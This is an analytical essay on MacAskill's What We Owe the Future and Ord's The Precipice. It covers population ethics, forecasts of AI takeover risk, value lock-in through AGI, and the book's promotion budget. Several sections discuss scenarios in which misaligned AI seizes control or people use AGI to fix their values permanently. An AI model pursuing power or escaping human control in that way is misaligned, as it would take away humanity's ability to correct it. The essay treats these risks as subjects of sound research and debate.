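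He admits that this sounds anti-intellectual, but there is some sense in it. If an argument ends in something plainly false, it is reasonable to reject the argument before finding the mistake. His substitute theory is less attractive. If astronomers found a very happy civilisation in a distant galaxy, average happiness would rise and having an ordinary happy child on Earth might become slightly wrong. Chappell replies to this sort of refusal that a gap in a theory isn't a solution, and that every complete theory of population has some ugly consequence.

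The refusal also weakens MacAskill's argument less than one might expect. To value humanity's survival, he needs only the step from A to B, that adding happy people at nobody's expense makes things better. One can accept that step and reject a later one on the way to Z. Alexander rejects the first step because he can see that the later ones lead to Z. He still hopes for a long and happy future, but he won't let that hope be used as a premise for further conclusions.

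### Will the future be good?

Even on the total view, humanity's survival is good only if future lives will be good on balance. MacAskill cautiously estimates that about 10 per cent of people today have lives below neutral. He expects wellbeing to rise as people get richer and morally better, as long as bad values don't get locked in and growth doesn't stop. He also argues that people often pursue good things for their own sake but seldom pursue bad things that way, so a future that people deliberately shape is more likely to be very good than very bad.

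Whether the total is positive depends on how badly off people are, as well as how many have good lives. If nine people have a wellbeing of 2 and the tenth is at −10, the total is 8, but if the tenth is at −20, it is −2. Some people also think that no amount of happiness for some can make up for extreme suffering in others. They could accept everything MacAskill says about average lives and still regard a vast future as a disaster. According to *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, the book never addresses the question of whether happiness can make up for such suffering. Clover's review finds that MacAskill also largely overlooks animals, whose numbers could change the total.

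The forecast of moral improvement is also open to doubt. City Journal, otherwise friendly to the book, objects that MacAskill treats moral progress like scientific progress. A visitor from the future could show us that their medicine worked but would struggle to show that their values were better than ours. Still, MacAskill's proposal doesn't require knowing which values are right. He wants a "morally exploratory" world, in which different societies try different ways of living and nobody settles the question too early.

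### Acting without knowing

MacAskill admits that someone in 1500 who wanted to improve the present day would have had little idea what to do. He compares humanity to an expedition into unknown country and offers three rules: do things that seem good across many possible futures, keep options open, and learn more. Clean energy and pandemic preparation satisfy the first rule. He emphasizes the other two more for AI and war between great powers, where it is harder to tell what would help. For individuals, he recommends donations, political activism, spreading good ideas and having children, but says choice of career matters most by far.

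Plant doesn't think longtermism looks like a moral revolution. We already have reason to prevent pandemics and wars, and GPT-4, released soon after the book, made AI an urgent concern for people alive now. He argues that if we can't see far ahead and so stick to what seems good today, our short-term and long-term priorities won't differ much. Alexander largely agrees. He tells readers under about fifty that unaligned AI might kill them and everyone they know, which is a simpler reason to worry than the welfare of people in the year 30,000. He also reports a reply from the forecaster Eli Lifland, who thinks longtermism is needed to put existential risk firmly ahead of other causes.

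MacAskill has explained that he mainly wanted to answer people who thought it crazy to try to improve the long-term future, and that ranking the options would take several more books. That explains why the book doesn't compare the options, but the gap in its argument remains.

Longtermism can justify spending far more to reduce extinction risk than concern for present people alone would. A project that cut the risk of human extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives in expectation, counting only the 8 billion people alive today. At £2,500 a life, roughly what the best charities need to save one, it would be worth up to £20 million. If 10<sup>14</sup> future people also count, it would save 100 million lives in expectation and be worth up to £250 billion. At £10 million, the project is worth funding whether or not future people are counted, but at £1 billion it is worth funding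 only if they are. The larger figure also depends on the total view or something near it and, as Thorstad argued, on humanity not soon dying out from another cause.

Whether one counts future people makes little practical difference while governments neglect dangers that would be worth reducing for the sake of the living alone. It would matter more for a remote shelter that let a few thousand people survive a catastrophe that killed everyone else. Someone who counts only present people would value the shelter for those few thousand lives, discounted by the probability of the catastrophe. On MacAskill's view, the survivors could be the ancestors of nearly everyone who will ever live.

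## What does What We Owe the Future say about AI?

MacAskill describes two AI dangers in a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* about values. People who control AGI could use it to keep their own values in force, or an AI with goals that nobody intended could take control itself. Either would be a case of value lock-in, his term for an event after which a single set of values governs the world for an extremely long time.

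Research that makes AI more obedient reduces the danger of a takeover, which would happen because AI didn't do what people wanted. But if nothing else changes, such research also makes lock-in by people easier, because rulers can only fix their values in place with AI that reliably does what they want.

### How a regime could become almost immortal

The online essay *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* points out that dictatorships have often ended with the dictator's natural death. Dictatorships also change or fall when heirs have their own ideas, officials drift from the founder's intentions, or enemies invade.

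MacAskill sees three ways a ruling group could get around its members' mortality. It might build AGI agents whose goals closely match its own and let them act on its behalf. It might write a description of the future it wants directly into an AGI. Or its members might avoid dying by "uploading" themselves, running detailed copies of their brains on computers.

Software can last because computers can copy it exactly. An AGI can move to new hardware when the old machine wears out, and it can keep back-ups. *AGI and Lock-in*, a separate treatment of the same idea, adds digital error correction, which works by storing information redundantly and repairing any part that has changed. Suppose that each copy of a file has a one in 1,000 chance of being corrupted in a given year. A single copy would probably not last a thousand years. If the regime keeps nine copies, compares them every year and restores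 the version that the majority share, it loses the file only when five copies go wrong in the same year. The chance of that is about one in eight trillion per year, or one in eight million over a million years. (The sum assumes that the copies fail independently, and a war or a clever saboteur could upset that.)

Exact copying doesn't stop later generations from interpreting a founder's wishes in their own way, as the followers of Muhammad and Confucius did. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that writing preserves very little of what a person thinks, but a future regime could preserve a whole mind, either a copied human one or a newly designed AGI, and get a mostly unambiguous answer by asking it about each new case.

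The regime would also have to be free of rivals. MacAskill thinks one value system might come to dominate the world, and that conquest is the most dramatic and may be the most likely way for this to happen. A private company or international body with AGI could become more powerful than any such organisation since the East India Company, which in effect ruled large areas of India. The loss of all competitors would remove one of the main forces that change values.

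The locked-in values needn't be cruel. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the examples of a permanent guarantee of democratic decisions, a ban on certain weapons, and reverence for a particular religion. MacAskill worries about well-meant lock-in too, because today's values probably contain mistakes that nobody has noticed. If Europeans had been able to lock in their values in 1700, for example, they would have locked in slavery too.

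MacAskill's ideal is the same long reflection that Ord proposes, and he thinks it would be worth spending many centuries on it before doing anything irreversible. Getting there involves what he calls the lock-in paradox, which is that some institutions, such as free speech, would have to be locked in to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He also suggests international norms to keep any one country from becoming too populous, by analogy with laws against business monopolies.

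### Would immortal machines keep their values?

The economist Robin Hanson agrees with most of the book but not with this part. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he argues that immortality produces neither a takeover nor stable values. He can easily imagine immortals competing with each other forever. Firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, and their values often change a great deal. People also change their values during their lives. Software is immortal too, but programmers have to keep altering it or it stops working properly.

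Hanson concludes that MacAskill must be assuming a power that somehow keeps its values stable and then imposes them everywhere. The only scenario he finds in the book that could produce such a power is Bostrom's, in which a single AI quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity. MacAskill writes that the change could be slower and could involve many AI systems, but Hanson complains that MacAskill doesn't show how lock-in would follow in those cases.

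Hanson is right about immortality alone, but his examples are less convincing against the fuller argument. Firms change partly because their staff leave and their customers want something new, and a regime run by copies of one mind would face less of both pressures. Still, a system that never changed would cope badly with a changing world, while one that kept learning might change its goals, and nobody has shown that an AI can learn for thousands of years without doing so.

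Hanson also objects to the remedy, because a central power strong enough to hold back competition between nations for centuries, so that everyone can reflect, would also be strong enough to lock in its own values. He thinks values would converge much faster under such a power than under open competition, and he complains that MacAskill doesn't consider this risk. MacAskill comes close to addressing it in his discussion of the lock-in paradox, but he doesn't explain who would restrain the institutions that restrain everyone else.

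### Which civilisation continues

In What We Owe the Future, MacAskill thinks it is a mistake to group AI takeover with other extinction risks, because a takeover would determine "not whether civilisation continues but which civilisation continues". Some takeovers would leave people alive, and even if one killed everyone, the AI systems would carry on a civilisation of their own. He calls it an open question how good or bad that civilisation would be. Ord does group takeover by unaligned AI with asteroids and engineered plagues, because all of them could destroy humanity's potential.

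Ord could accept much of this. By his definition, a machine civilisation that achieved everything worth achieving might not count as an existential catastrophe, but one that filled space with something worthless plainly would. In his review *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), published two weeks after the book, the forecaster Eli Lifland says he thinks a worthless civilisation is at least 95 per cent likely if the AI is misaligned. He argues that most of the many goals a machine might have would produce a world with almost no value by human standards.

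The two philosophers differ more about what humanity would do with the future if it kept control. In an endnote, MacAskill puts the expected value of civilisation's survival at less than 1 per cent of the best future we could feasibly achieve. He reports that Ord thinks humanity has about an even chance of getting close to that future if it avoids a major catastrophe over the next few centuries.

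Suppose the best feasible future scores 100 points and a future under misaligned AI scores zero. On Ord's view, survival is worth about 50 points, so removing a 10 per cent risk of takeover gains 5 points. On MacAskill's view, survival is worth at most 1 point, so removing a 3 per cent risk gains at most 0.03, while making the surviving future 50 per cent better gains up to 0.5. This largely explains why he treats AI as a question about values. He says it is also his main reason for avoiding the phrase "existential risk", which doesn't separate making the future longer from making it better.

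### Three per cent, in an endnote

MacAskill estimates the chance of AI takeover in the same endnote, number 22 to the second chapter: "I put that possibility at around 3 percent this century". The hardcover includes only some of the notes, and the full set is on the website *End Notes*, but this one is printed on page 274, so the figure dates from publication in August 2022. It is three times the 1 per cent he gave in 2020 for existential risk from all causes.

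In the note, MacAskill also gives a 35 per cent chance of stagnation this century, in which economic growth slows down. He considers this the most likely course for the world. He gives a 30 per cent chance that growth becomes faster than exponential, perhaps because of AI. He also thinks that most of the risk we face comes from scenarios with a hot or cold war between great powers.

MacAskill doesn't directly state when he expects AGI, so Lifland estimates this from the note. Nearly all routes to faster-than-exponential growth involve transformative AI, so adding the 30 per cent for such growth to the 3 per cent for takeover gives about a one in three chance of transformative AI by 2100. Dividing 3 by 33 then gives about a 9 per cent chance of takeover if transformative AI arrives.

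Lifland belongs to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with good track records. The newsletter Future Matters reports that, at about the same time, the group estimated a 25 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI takeover by 2100, and a 32 per cent chance of AGI within twenty years.

| Who | Chance of advanced AI | Chance of takeover if it arrives | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
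| MacAskill, 2022 | about 33% by 2100 | about 9% | 3% |
| Ord, 2020 | 50% within 100 years | 20% | 10% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 81% by 2100 | about 31% | 25% |
| Lifland, 2022 | 80% by 2100 | about 44% | 35% |

MacAskill's figure is a bit less than a third of Ord's. His lower chance of advanced AI accounts for a factor of 1.5, and his greater optimism about what would follow accounts for a factor of 2.2. The comparison is rough, because they mean slightly different things by "advanced AI" and "disaster", and Ord's estimate covers the hundred years to 2120.

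MacAskill gave his reasons for optimism when he answered readers' questions around publication day. He expected AI systems such as language models to help a lot with safety research. He thought societies were very cautious about new technology, and that governments would happily slow it down. He doubted that AGI would come very soon or that AI would leap from below human level to far above it almost overnight, so he expected the world to react in time. He was also unconvinced by the arguments that alignment is extremely hard. He added that much of the danger lay in the fast scenarios he doubted, and that his optimism did not mean everything was fine.

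Some of these reasons look weaker now. Forecasters expect AGI much sooner than they did then, and the AI companies have raced each other. The weakest seems to be the belief that governments would be willing to slow AI development.

### The safety researchers' complaint

Lifland was 90 per cent confident that 3 per cent was too low. His own estimate was 35 per cent, which he reached by extending Carlsmith's six steps to 2100 and multiplying his probabilities for them (80, 85, 75, 90, 80 and 95 per cent). Carlsmith's original figure was 5 per cent. (Lifland first published 40 per cent, until a reader checked the multiplication.) The two differed most on two steps. Carlsmith put the probability that aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive at 40 per cent, and Lifland put it at 75. Carlsmith also gave 40 per cent to the AI's pursuit of power ending with humanity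 losing control altogether, and Lifland gave 80. Two AI safety researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report were more pessimistic than Lifland. Daniel Kokotajlo gave 65 per cent for a catastrophe by 2070, and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave more than 77.

These are the views of people who had chosen to spend their time on AI risk. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median for human extinction from AI by 2100 was also 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was far lower. Extinction is a narrower outcome than takeover. Even so, MacAskill's estimate was not eccentric, though it was low for the movement he was introducing to the public. Lifland also gathered that the estimate was closer to a personal impression than to a judgement that fully accounted for the views of people who disagreed with him.

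Lifland's complaint about emphasis is harder to answer. MacAskill discusses people using AI to entrench their values before he discusses AI takeover, although nobody yet knew how to make an AGI that would reliably serve anyone. He devotes a chapter to stagnation, which Lifland and four other Samotsvety forecasters gave a 5 per cent chance. On whether it would be good to speed up AI, MacAskill writes "I just don't know", partly because faster AI might prevent stagnation. Lifland thought it would be bad. He also doubted that it made much sense to ask how long easily mined coal would last, because the periods in question were 50 or even 300 years and AI would very probably have transformed the world by then.

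Much of this disagreement comes from different estimates of how likely advanced AI is. If it has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century, the combined chance of stagnation and all other outcomes is 20 per cent.

Another member of the Effective Altruism Forum went further, calling the book confused about AI risk and saying that almost nobody in the field used its method. The charge of confusion seems wrong, because someone who thinks AI takeover has a 3 per cent chance, and that human rule might waste nearly all of the future's value anyway, has good reason to write at length about values. But the book did understate the urgency, and readers could easily miss this because the number that would have shown how much MacAskill disagreed with other longtermists was on page 274.

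### Why AI got so little space

That August, MacAskill told readers that the book would have had "a lot more on AI" and many more numbers if he had been writing for effective altruists. He had left out a ranking of priorities partly because assessing the size of the AI risk alone would have taken a whole book, and partly because the ranking might soon have gone out of date.

MacAskill also considered how the public would react. The research organisation Rethink Priorities had tested messages on educated members of the public, and longtermism and existential risk both did fairly well, but AI risk did not. When people were asked how much the government should prepare for about ten risks, AI came last. MacAskill found that many people hated the idea of AI risk and saw it as a preoccupation of the technology industry or a doomsday cult. He also left out digital minds.

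In the same reply he wrote that people working on existential risk, including him, typically thought the large majority of it came from AI. This is compatible with the endnote about great-power war, since a war might push countries into building dangerous AI. But a reader of the book would hardly guess that its author held this view. Lifland worried that newcomers would feel misled when they met effective altruists and found that most of them considered AI the biggest long-term risk, many by a large margin. He made clear that he believed MacAskill was being honest and that his concern was the framing. MacAskill thanked him for "an excellent example of constructive critical engagement" but said he was too overloaded to reply in full.

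What We Owe the Future played AI down, but coverage of the book still discussed it. MacAskill noticed hostile reactions to AI risk on Twitter even though AI takeover was only a small part of the book. On 30 August 2022, New York magazine ran a piece by Eric Levitz headlined "Why Effective Altruists Fear the AI Apocalypse", which presented the book's ideas mainly as a reason to fear AI. Meanwhile, people inside the effective altruism movement were complaining that the book had too little about AI.

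### What MacAskill has changed since

MacAskill has changed his mind most about the speed of technological progress. In 2022 he thought stagnation was the most likely course for the century. In March 2025, he and Moorhouse argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They think this should happen once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, even if AI never starts a cycle of improving its own software, developers soon stop adding computing power, and the efficiency of AI programs improves more slowly.

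That affects the 3 per cent estimate. If the chance of advanced AI this century is 90 per cent and the chance of takeover given its arrival is still the 9 per cent implied by the endnote, the risk of takeover is about 8 per cent, close to Ord's original figure. But MacAskill may have changed the 9 per cent too.

MacAskill's own work has also moved toward AI. In 2025 he told 80,000 Hours why he now worked only on AGI, and said that society was "careening towards" a world of trillions of AI beings without any idea of what a good version of that world would look like. He is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI.

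MacAskill's priorities still differ from his critics', however. He and Moorhouse list AI takeover as one of several "grand challenges", alongside highly destructive technologies, the concentration of power, and value lock-in. In the *Better Futures* essays, published that August, MacAskill listed preventing a dictatorship after AGI among the first priorities, along with slowing the intelligence explosion and deciding how to govern space. Other longtermists have shifted some attention from AI takeover to people seizing power with AI, so the order of topics in the 2022 book looks less odd now than it did to Lifland. The essay that noted how often a dictator's death ends a dictatorship supports some of this shift but argues that the two risks are probably not of similar size, since the effects of most actions fade within years or centuries.

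MacAskill has also made the claim about lock-in broader and less absolute. He now writes of "persistent path-dependence", meaning events whose effects would last extremely long and whose value is somewhat predictable. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, he lists six possible causes: AGI-enforced institutions, world power concentrated in very few hands, large-scale space settlement, immortal beings, newly designed kinds of beings, and the ability to alter oneself in lasting ways. He isn't very confident that these will happen, but thinks they are likely enough that steering them would be very valuable. AGI-enforced institutions give him a partial answer to Hanson, because several powers could agree on a treaty and have machines enforce it without any one power conquering the rest, though this still depends on the machines' goals staying fixed.

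In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill writes that the case for this work depends on how compelling the concrete actions are, and he calls the ones he lists only potential actions at this stage.

In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that nobody should aim for a particular utopia, because we don't know enough about what the best future would be and might make today's mistakes permanent. He argued that a coalition of democracies building superintelligence together would be safer than any single government or company doing it alone. The coalition probably would be safer, since its members could check each other. But if it had superintelligence and no serious rival, it would also be the kind of central power Hanson had warned about, and its members might agree on values that later generations would want to change. One proposal in *Better Futures*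 addresses this by making such commitments explicitly temporary.

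## How was What We Owe the Future promoted, and who paid?

Ord and MacAskill both wrote for the general public, but only MacAskill got a proper launch. *The Precipice* came out in Britain less than three weeks before the country's first lockdown in March 2020, and in the United States the day after it began. The pandemic made the subject topical but closed most of the places where Ord could have talked about it. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave the Centre for Effective Altruism $38,350 in two grants to promote the book. In 2022, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity MacAskill co-founded, was posting free copies almost anywhere in the world to people who signed up for its newsletter. It delayed telling its podcast listeners about the offer because staff were already struggling to ship the books people had asked for.

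Oneworld bought the British rights to MacAskill's book when he was 31. According to The Bookseller, it was then called *The Million Year View* and was due in spring 2022. By publication it was a "superlead", one of the titles a publisher promotes most heavily. MacAskill had started on it in 2017 and gave it about 90 per cent of his time from March 2020 to December 2021. He told 80,000 Hours that a "small army" had worked on it, including specialists on climate change and great-power war and a fact checker who worked nearly full time for almost a year. He guessed that the book had taken more than a decade of working time in total, including almost two years of fact-checking. Even at an assumed $50,000 a year, that labour would be worth more than half a million dollars, not counting advertising.

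MacAskill thanked Abie Rohrig for running the publicity campaign, and said that Rohrig joined the team only after the book was written. In Britain, the public relations firm Riot Communications organised a campaign that The Bookseller's *William MacAskill on influencing the lives of future generations* called major. The plan included commissioning novelists to imagine happy futures, because MacAskill thought fiction had plenty of terrible futures and very few good ones. A code printed in the book led readers to his own attempt to imagine a good future.

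### From pre-orders to The Daily Show

The campaign began with people who already agreed with MacAskill. Scott Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten that in March 2022 the movement's leaders asked everyone to pre-order the book. He did, and his copy arrived in August. A web page called *What We Owe The Future EA April pre-order campaign* offered people who ordered early a chance to discuss the book with MacAskill over Zoom.

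Preorders persuade booksellers to stock more copies and display them better. They also count toward first-week sales, which improves a book's chances of reaching the bestseller lists. The team told supporters that it needed "organic" sales, meaning orders of twenty copies or fewer from individual buyers, and that big giveaways would have to wait until after publication. One supporter suggested that anyone who bought more than 25 copies could win a two-day trip to the campus of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange, and dinner with MacAskill, Bostrom and FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. Others pointed out that bulk orders don't improve a book's ranking. Another wanted expert help with the tricks of the book trade, and somebody objected that a place on a bestseller list wasn't worth any risk to the movement's reputation.

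The team scheduled the public pre-order drive for mid-June, eight weeks before release. Publishers Weekly ran an interview with MacAskill, *Future People Count* (2022), on 20 June. The economist Tyler Cowen recorded an interview for his podcast Conversations with Tyler, *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022), on 7 July. Sam Harris released the Making Sense episode *How Much Does the Future Matter?* (2022) on 14 August, two days before the book came out in the United States.

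On publication day, 16 August, MacAskill asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to leave honest reviews on Amazon and Goodreads. He explained that he was sharing different shops' links in different places because a spread of booksellers helps with bestseller lists. A commenter asked why the e-book wasn't free if the aim was to spread the idea. MacAskill replied that the publisher set the price, and that he would love the movement to have its own non-profit publisher. All the proceeds were to go to charity. Swedish, Dutch and Korean editions were already on the way.

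By 17 August, one admirer had found ten podcast appearances and eleven articles. A supporter's list dated 23 September had 21 podcasts, 32 articles and 8 other items. The articles included long profiles in the *New Yorker* and *Time*, which ran its profile as the cover story. MacAskill wrote or co-wrote six of the articles, for the *New York Times*, the *Atlantic*, *Foreign Affairs*, the *Washington Post*, the BBC and Big Think. The other items included a question-and-answer session on Reddit and animated films by the YouTube channels Kurzgesagt, Rational Animations and Primer.

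That list shows fairly well how much attention the book got, but not how much of it the campaign arranged. It includes hostile reviews, a critical post on the movement's own forum and the publisher's web page for the book. It doesn't separate paid items from unpaid ones, and it leaves out advertising. "Ads for the book were everywhere," wrote Piper in a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, also titled *What We Owe The Future*. Piper had seen the successful but modest launch of MacAskill's first book, *Doing Good Better*, and took the difference as a sign of how rich and well connected effective altruism had become. In September MacAskill also appeared on *The Daily Show*, an American television news and comedy programme.

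Alexander joked that if the point of publishing a book is to have a publicity campaign, MacAskill "is the greatest English writer since Shakespeare". He attributed the coverage to the movement's money and organisation, and to its decision to make the word "longtermism" famous. In October, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) listed the book and the "flurry of mainstream media coverage" among the things that had moved longtermism from the fringe of the movement to its forefront.

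MacAskill worried that the publicity would spread the idea that there was a single effective altruist view for somebody to represent. He said he saw himself as representing only himself, but he knew that people would take his words as speaking for effective altruism, more so after the profiles. Asked what he should do about it, he said he didn't know and asked for advice.

### The money

Some of the spending is on record because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants. Two far more striking figures come from *The Grift Brothers*, an article Torres wrote for Truthdig about a month after FTX collapsed in November 2022. Torres attributed both to one unnamed person with direct knowledge of the matter.

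| Amount | What it was for | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **Documented** | | |
| $38,350 | promoting *The Precipice* (two grants to the Centre for Effective Altruism) | grant record, Open Philanthropy |
| $75,617 | repaying student groups for copies of *What We Owe the Future* (Effective Ventures Foundation USA) | grant record, Open Philanthropy |
| $37,128 | the same (Effective Ventures Foundation, Britain) | grant record, Open Philanthropy |
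| $80,500 | an essay contest on *What We Owe the Future* | grant record, Open Philanthropy |
| **Claimed** | | |
| $12,000 a month | fee of one PR firm promoting *What We Owe the Future* | unnamed source, Truthdig |
| $10 million | upper limit "floated" for the whole promotional budget | the same source, Truthdig |

The three documented grants for MacAskill's book total $193,245, about five times what Open Philanthropy gave to promote Ord's. Most of this money was for recruitment. Two of the grants reimbursed student organisers who bought copies for reading groups and club events, and would cover about 4,500 books at an assumed $25 each. Open Philanthropy filed these grants under growing the community of people who work to reduce global catastrophic risks. The third grant paid for prizes, judges, marketing and more copies for the essay contest run by Michael West and collaborators. Copies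 bought this way weren't the "organic" sales the campaign had wanted before publication, so the grants make little sense as an attempt to climb the bestseller lists.

These grants can't account for the whole cost, because they don't cover Rohrig's work, the PR firms or the advertisements Piper kept seeing, and the two publishers had their own budgets. It's also unclear who paid Riot Communications, since The Bookseller doesn't name the firm's client.

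MacAskill had ties to FTX, but neither Crary (2023) nor Torres's source connects its grants to the book. In 2012, when he first knew Bankman-Fried, MacAskill encouraged him to earn a lot of money and give it away, and he later advised FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund. Crary records in *Radical Philosophy* that the fund committed large sums to two organisations close to MacAskill, $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, which he also advised. Torres's source named Moskovitz as one of the people whose money made a $10 million ceiling thinkable.

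### The $10 million claim

The $10 million figure first appeared in *What “longtermism” gets wrong about climate change* (Torres, 2022), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where Torres wrote of an "enormous promotional budget of roughly $10 million". The Truthdig article a few weeks later gave more detail but made a weaker claim, that MacAskill's team had "even floated a total promotional budget ceiling" of that size.

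A team that floats a budget ceiling of $10 million is discussing the most it might spend, and it may later approve a tenth of that and spend even less. But some people later wrote as if the money had been provided or spent. A reader of the *Bulletin* article asked, "How'd this guy get $10,000,000 to promote his book?" Later, a member of the effective altruism movement who thought *The Precipice* was the better and more influential book found it odd that "millions were spent" on MacAskill's. When others asked for his source, he couldn't find one apart from Torres and told them to disregard the remark.

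One sceptic calculated that, at $12,000 a month each, it would take nearly 140 PR firms working for six months to use up $10 million. He couldn't see how anyone would spend that much without buying a Super Bowl advertisement, and wondered whether somebody had added a zero or two. His calculation shows that PR fees alone couldn't explain the figure, but a campaign can also spend almost any amount on online advertisements, video sponsorships and free books. At $25 a copy, $10 million would buy 400,000 books.

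The monthly fee is much easier to believe. If four firms had each charged $12,000 a month for six months, the bill would have been $288,000. With the documented grants, the total would be about $480,000. Advertising could raise that considerably, perhaps past $1 million, but there is no record of anyone spending close to $10 million.

John Halstead of MacAskill's team, who had done the climate research for the book, protested against the *Bulletin* article in Halstead (2022), *A letter to the Bulletin of Atomic Scientists*. Torres had claimed that the acknowledgements thanked five climate experts whom nobody had consulted. Halstead replied that the team had consulted about 106 experts, including four of those five, and that the fifth had no time to help when contacted and was thanked by mistake. The *Bulletin* declined to correct the article, saying that an editor's note gave readers the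 other side. Neither Halstead's letter nor the comments the team left under the article mention the budget.

That silence may not mean much. Halstead was dealing with an accusation of research misconduct, which he considered far more serious, and as a researcher he may not have known the marketing budget. In August, before the claim appeared, MacAskill had said that some criticism was well worth answering, such as Setiya's review, but that it was often best not to engage with clear misrepresentation. A forum member warned him then that silence would look damning to many people. Publishing the total budget would have settled the question of how much was spent.

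### Choosing a mild definition

Torres also objects to what the campaign promoted. In 2019, MacAskill proposed reserving the unqualified term "longtermism" for the milder view. He wrote that "we'd achieve most of what we want to achieve" if the public came to see the long-run future as one important priority and acted on it.

Torres concludes that MacAskill picked the mild definition of longtermism "essentially, for marketing reasons", and points out that MacAskill called himself more sympathetic to the strong view and thought it probably right. The 2019 post supports much of this, since the first reason MacAskill gives there is public appeal. He also wanted to fix the word's meaning before it became muddled, as he thought had happened with "effective altruism", which many people confuse with utilitarianism. And he didn't want to emulate totalitarian Marxism and fascism, the examples that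 first came to mind when he tried to think of movements that had declared one thing the most important of all.

The discussion under the post is also some evidence that MacAskill did not choose the definition simply for its appeal. His first draft of the mild version was fairly demanding. It held that future people matter just as much as people alive today, that society wrongly favours the living, and that we should do something about it. Ord had suggested a looser definition of longtermism as a philosophy "especially concerned with improving the long-term future", much as environmentalism is about the environment. Several commenters wanted to soften the clause about equal importance. One reported that even at effective altruism events he had met people who gave future generations no weight.

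MacAskill resisted because he wanted to exclude a common practice in economics, discounting future wellbeing by something like 1.5 per cent a year simply because it is in the future. At that rate, a person living 300 years from now counts for about one eighty-seventh as much as someone alive today, and a person living 1,000 years from now for about one three-millionth. Someone who discounts this way can therefore say that future people matter and still ignore nearly all of them.

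MacAskill also had some evidence that the demanding version would be popular. He and Aron Vallinder, a researcher who later worked on the book, had asked Americans with university degrees whether people in the distant future matter just as much as those alive today, and he concluded from their answers that the idea already had broad appeal. Another researcher warned him that people tend to agree with almost any statement that one group matters as much as another, because nobody wants to be seen saying otherwise. MacAskill accepted that this would inflate the result, but thought a definition should be judged by whether people would endorse the statement.

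He had nevertheless dropped the clause about equal importance by November 2021, when he settled on "a key moral priority" as the book's wording. An economist who discounts at 1.5 per cent might well object to the 2019 draft but could accept the final version, at least if "long-term" means a century or two.

Arguing in public for a weaker claim than the one you hold isn't dishonest if you also believe the weaker claim and give your real reasons for it. MacAskill worked out his ideas on a public forum and defended the strong view in academic papers under his own name. On publication day he told the forum that the book was about longtermism "in its 'weak' form". But few people who bought the book will have read the forum or the papers. Someone who was persuaded by the weaker claim and then joined the movement would have found that many of its leading members, including MacAskill, leaned towards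 a far more demanding one. Lifland had a similar worry about newcomers and AI.

Some members of the movement would have preferred to leave out the philosophy and just tell people that a catastrophe might kill them within a few decades. MacAskill thought this was a good line of argument, but saw no conflict between it and concern for future generations. One reader feared that discussing engineered pandemics in a popular book might give terrorists ideas. MacAskill replied that he had taken extensive advice on that danger and had mentioned only what was already part of public discussion.

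### Where did the digital people go?

If computers could run minds that think and feel, a galaxy could hold far more people than a planet. Torres notes that Greaves and MacAskill, in their 2021 paper, estimated about 10<sup>45</sup> possible digital lives in the Milky Way, about twenty billion billion billion times the 50 quadrillion future people in *What We Owe the Future*. MacAskill gave The Bookseller a smaller number, 80 trillion, based on humanity lasting as long as a typical mammal species.

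A Reddit user asked MacAskill that summer whether the book discussed the wellbeing of digital minds, which the user thought most people would find "too crazy-weird". MacAskill answered that he had really wanted to discuss it because he considered it very important, but "ended up just not having space". He linked to a paper on the subject that Bostrom had co-written.

Torres doesn't believe him, and thinks the real reason was fear that the idea would put off the public and do "brand damage" by letting critics say that longtermists cared more about computer simulations than about people in trouble now. Torres calls this a guess, and it is a reasonable one. The book spends five pages on 954 copies of the same human figure, so space can't be the full explanation. MacAskill also told a forum member that he would have been more willing to include speculative arguments in a book for effective altruists,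 so the audience did affect what went in. His answer on Reddit could still be true, because an author who is short of space first cuts whatever would take longest to explain to his readers, and explaining whether a computer program can be a person would take many pages.

The omission's effect on the argument matters more than its motive. Leaving out digital people weakened MacAskill's case, because it excluded nearly all the lives he could have counted. A reader persuaded by the figure of 50 quadrillion people hasn't been tricked by the inclusion of simulations. But the omission hides how far the same reasoning can be taken. Many people would be more suspicious of MacAskill's argument about our duties to future generations if they learned that, by his own academic estimates, almost all the people in those generations might be digital.

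Torres overstates how thoroughly the subject disappeared. In the Salon essay, Torres allows only one exception, a passage about digital workers who could keep research going, but the book also discusses rulers who might upload their minds to escape death. The publisher also raises the topic in its description on the bookseller Hive's page, *What We Owe The Future*, inviting buyers to prepare for "a planet where the most sophisticated beings are digital and not human".

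## What did reviewers praise and attack?

Newspaper critics mostly liked *The Precipice*. *What We Owe the Future* drew many more reviewers, who disagreed far more. Some found it inspiring, and others found it silly or dangerous. By 2022 longtermism had rich supporters and determined opponents, so reviewers of MacAskill's book were often judging the movement behind it.

### The Precipice and the pandemic

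The first British reviews of *The Precipice* came out within days of publication, before the country's first lockdown. In the *Evening Standard*, David Sexton called the book a "startling and rigorous contribution". Bryan Appleyard, in the *Sunday Times*, thought Ord's treatment of the science "exemplary" but was sceptical about some of the moral philosophy, and doubted that the book would change humanity's self-destructive habits. In *How close is humanity to destroying itself?*, a review for the *Spectator*, Chivers (2020) admired Ord's love of humanity and his way of answering objections in advance. He found the remedies "woolly" at times, because Ord often recommends prudence and caution without making clear what governments should do.

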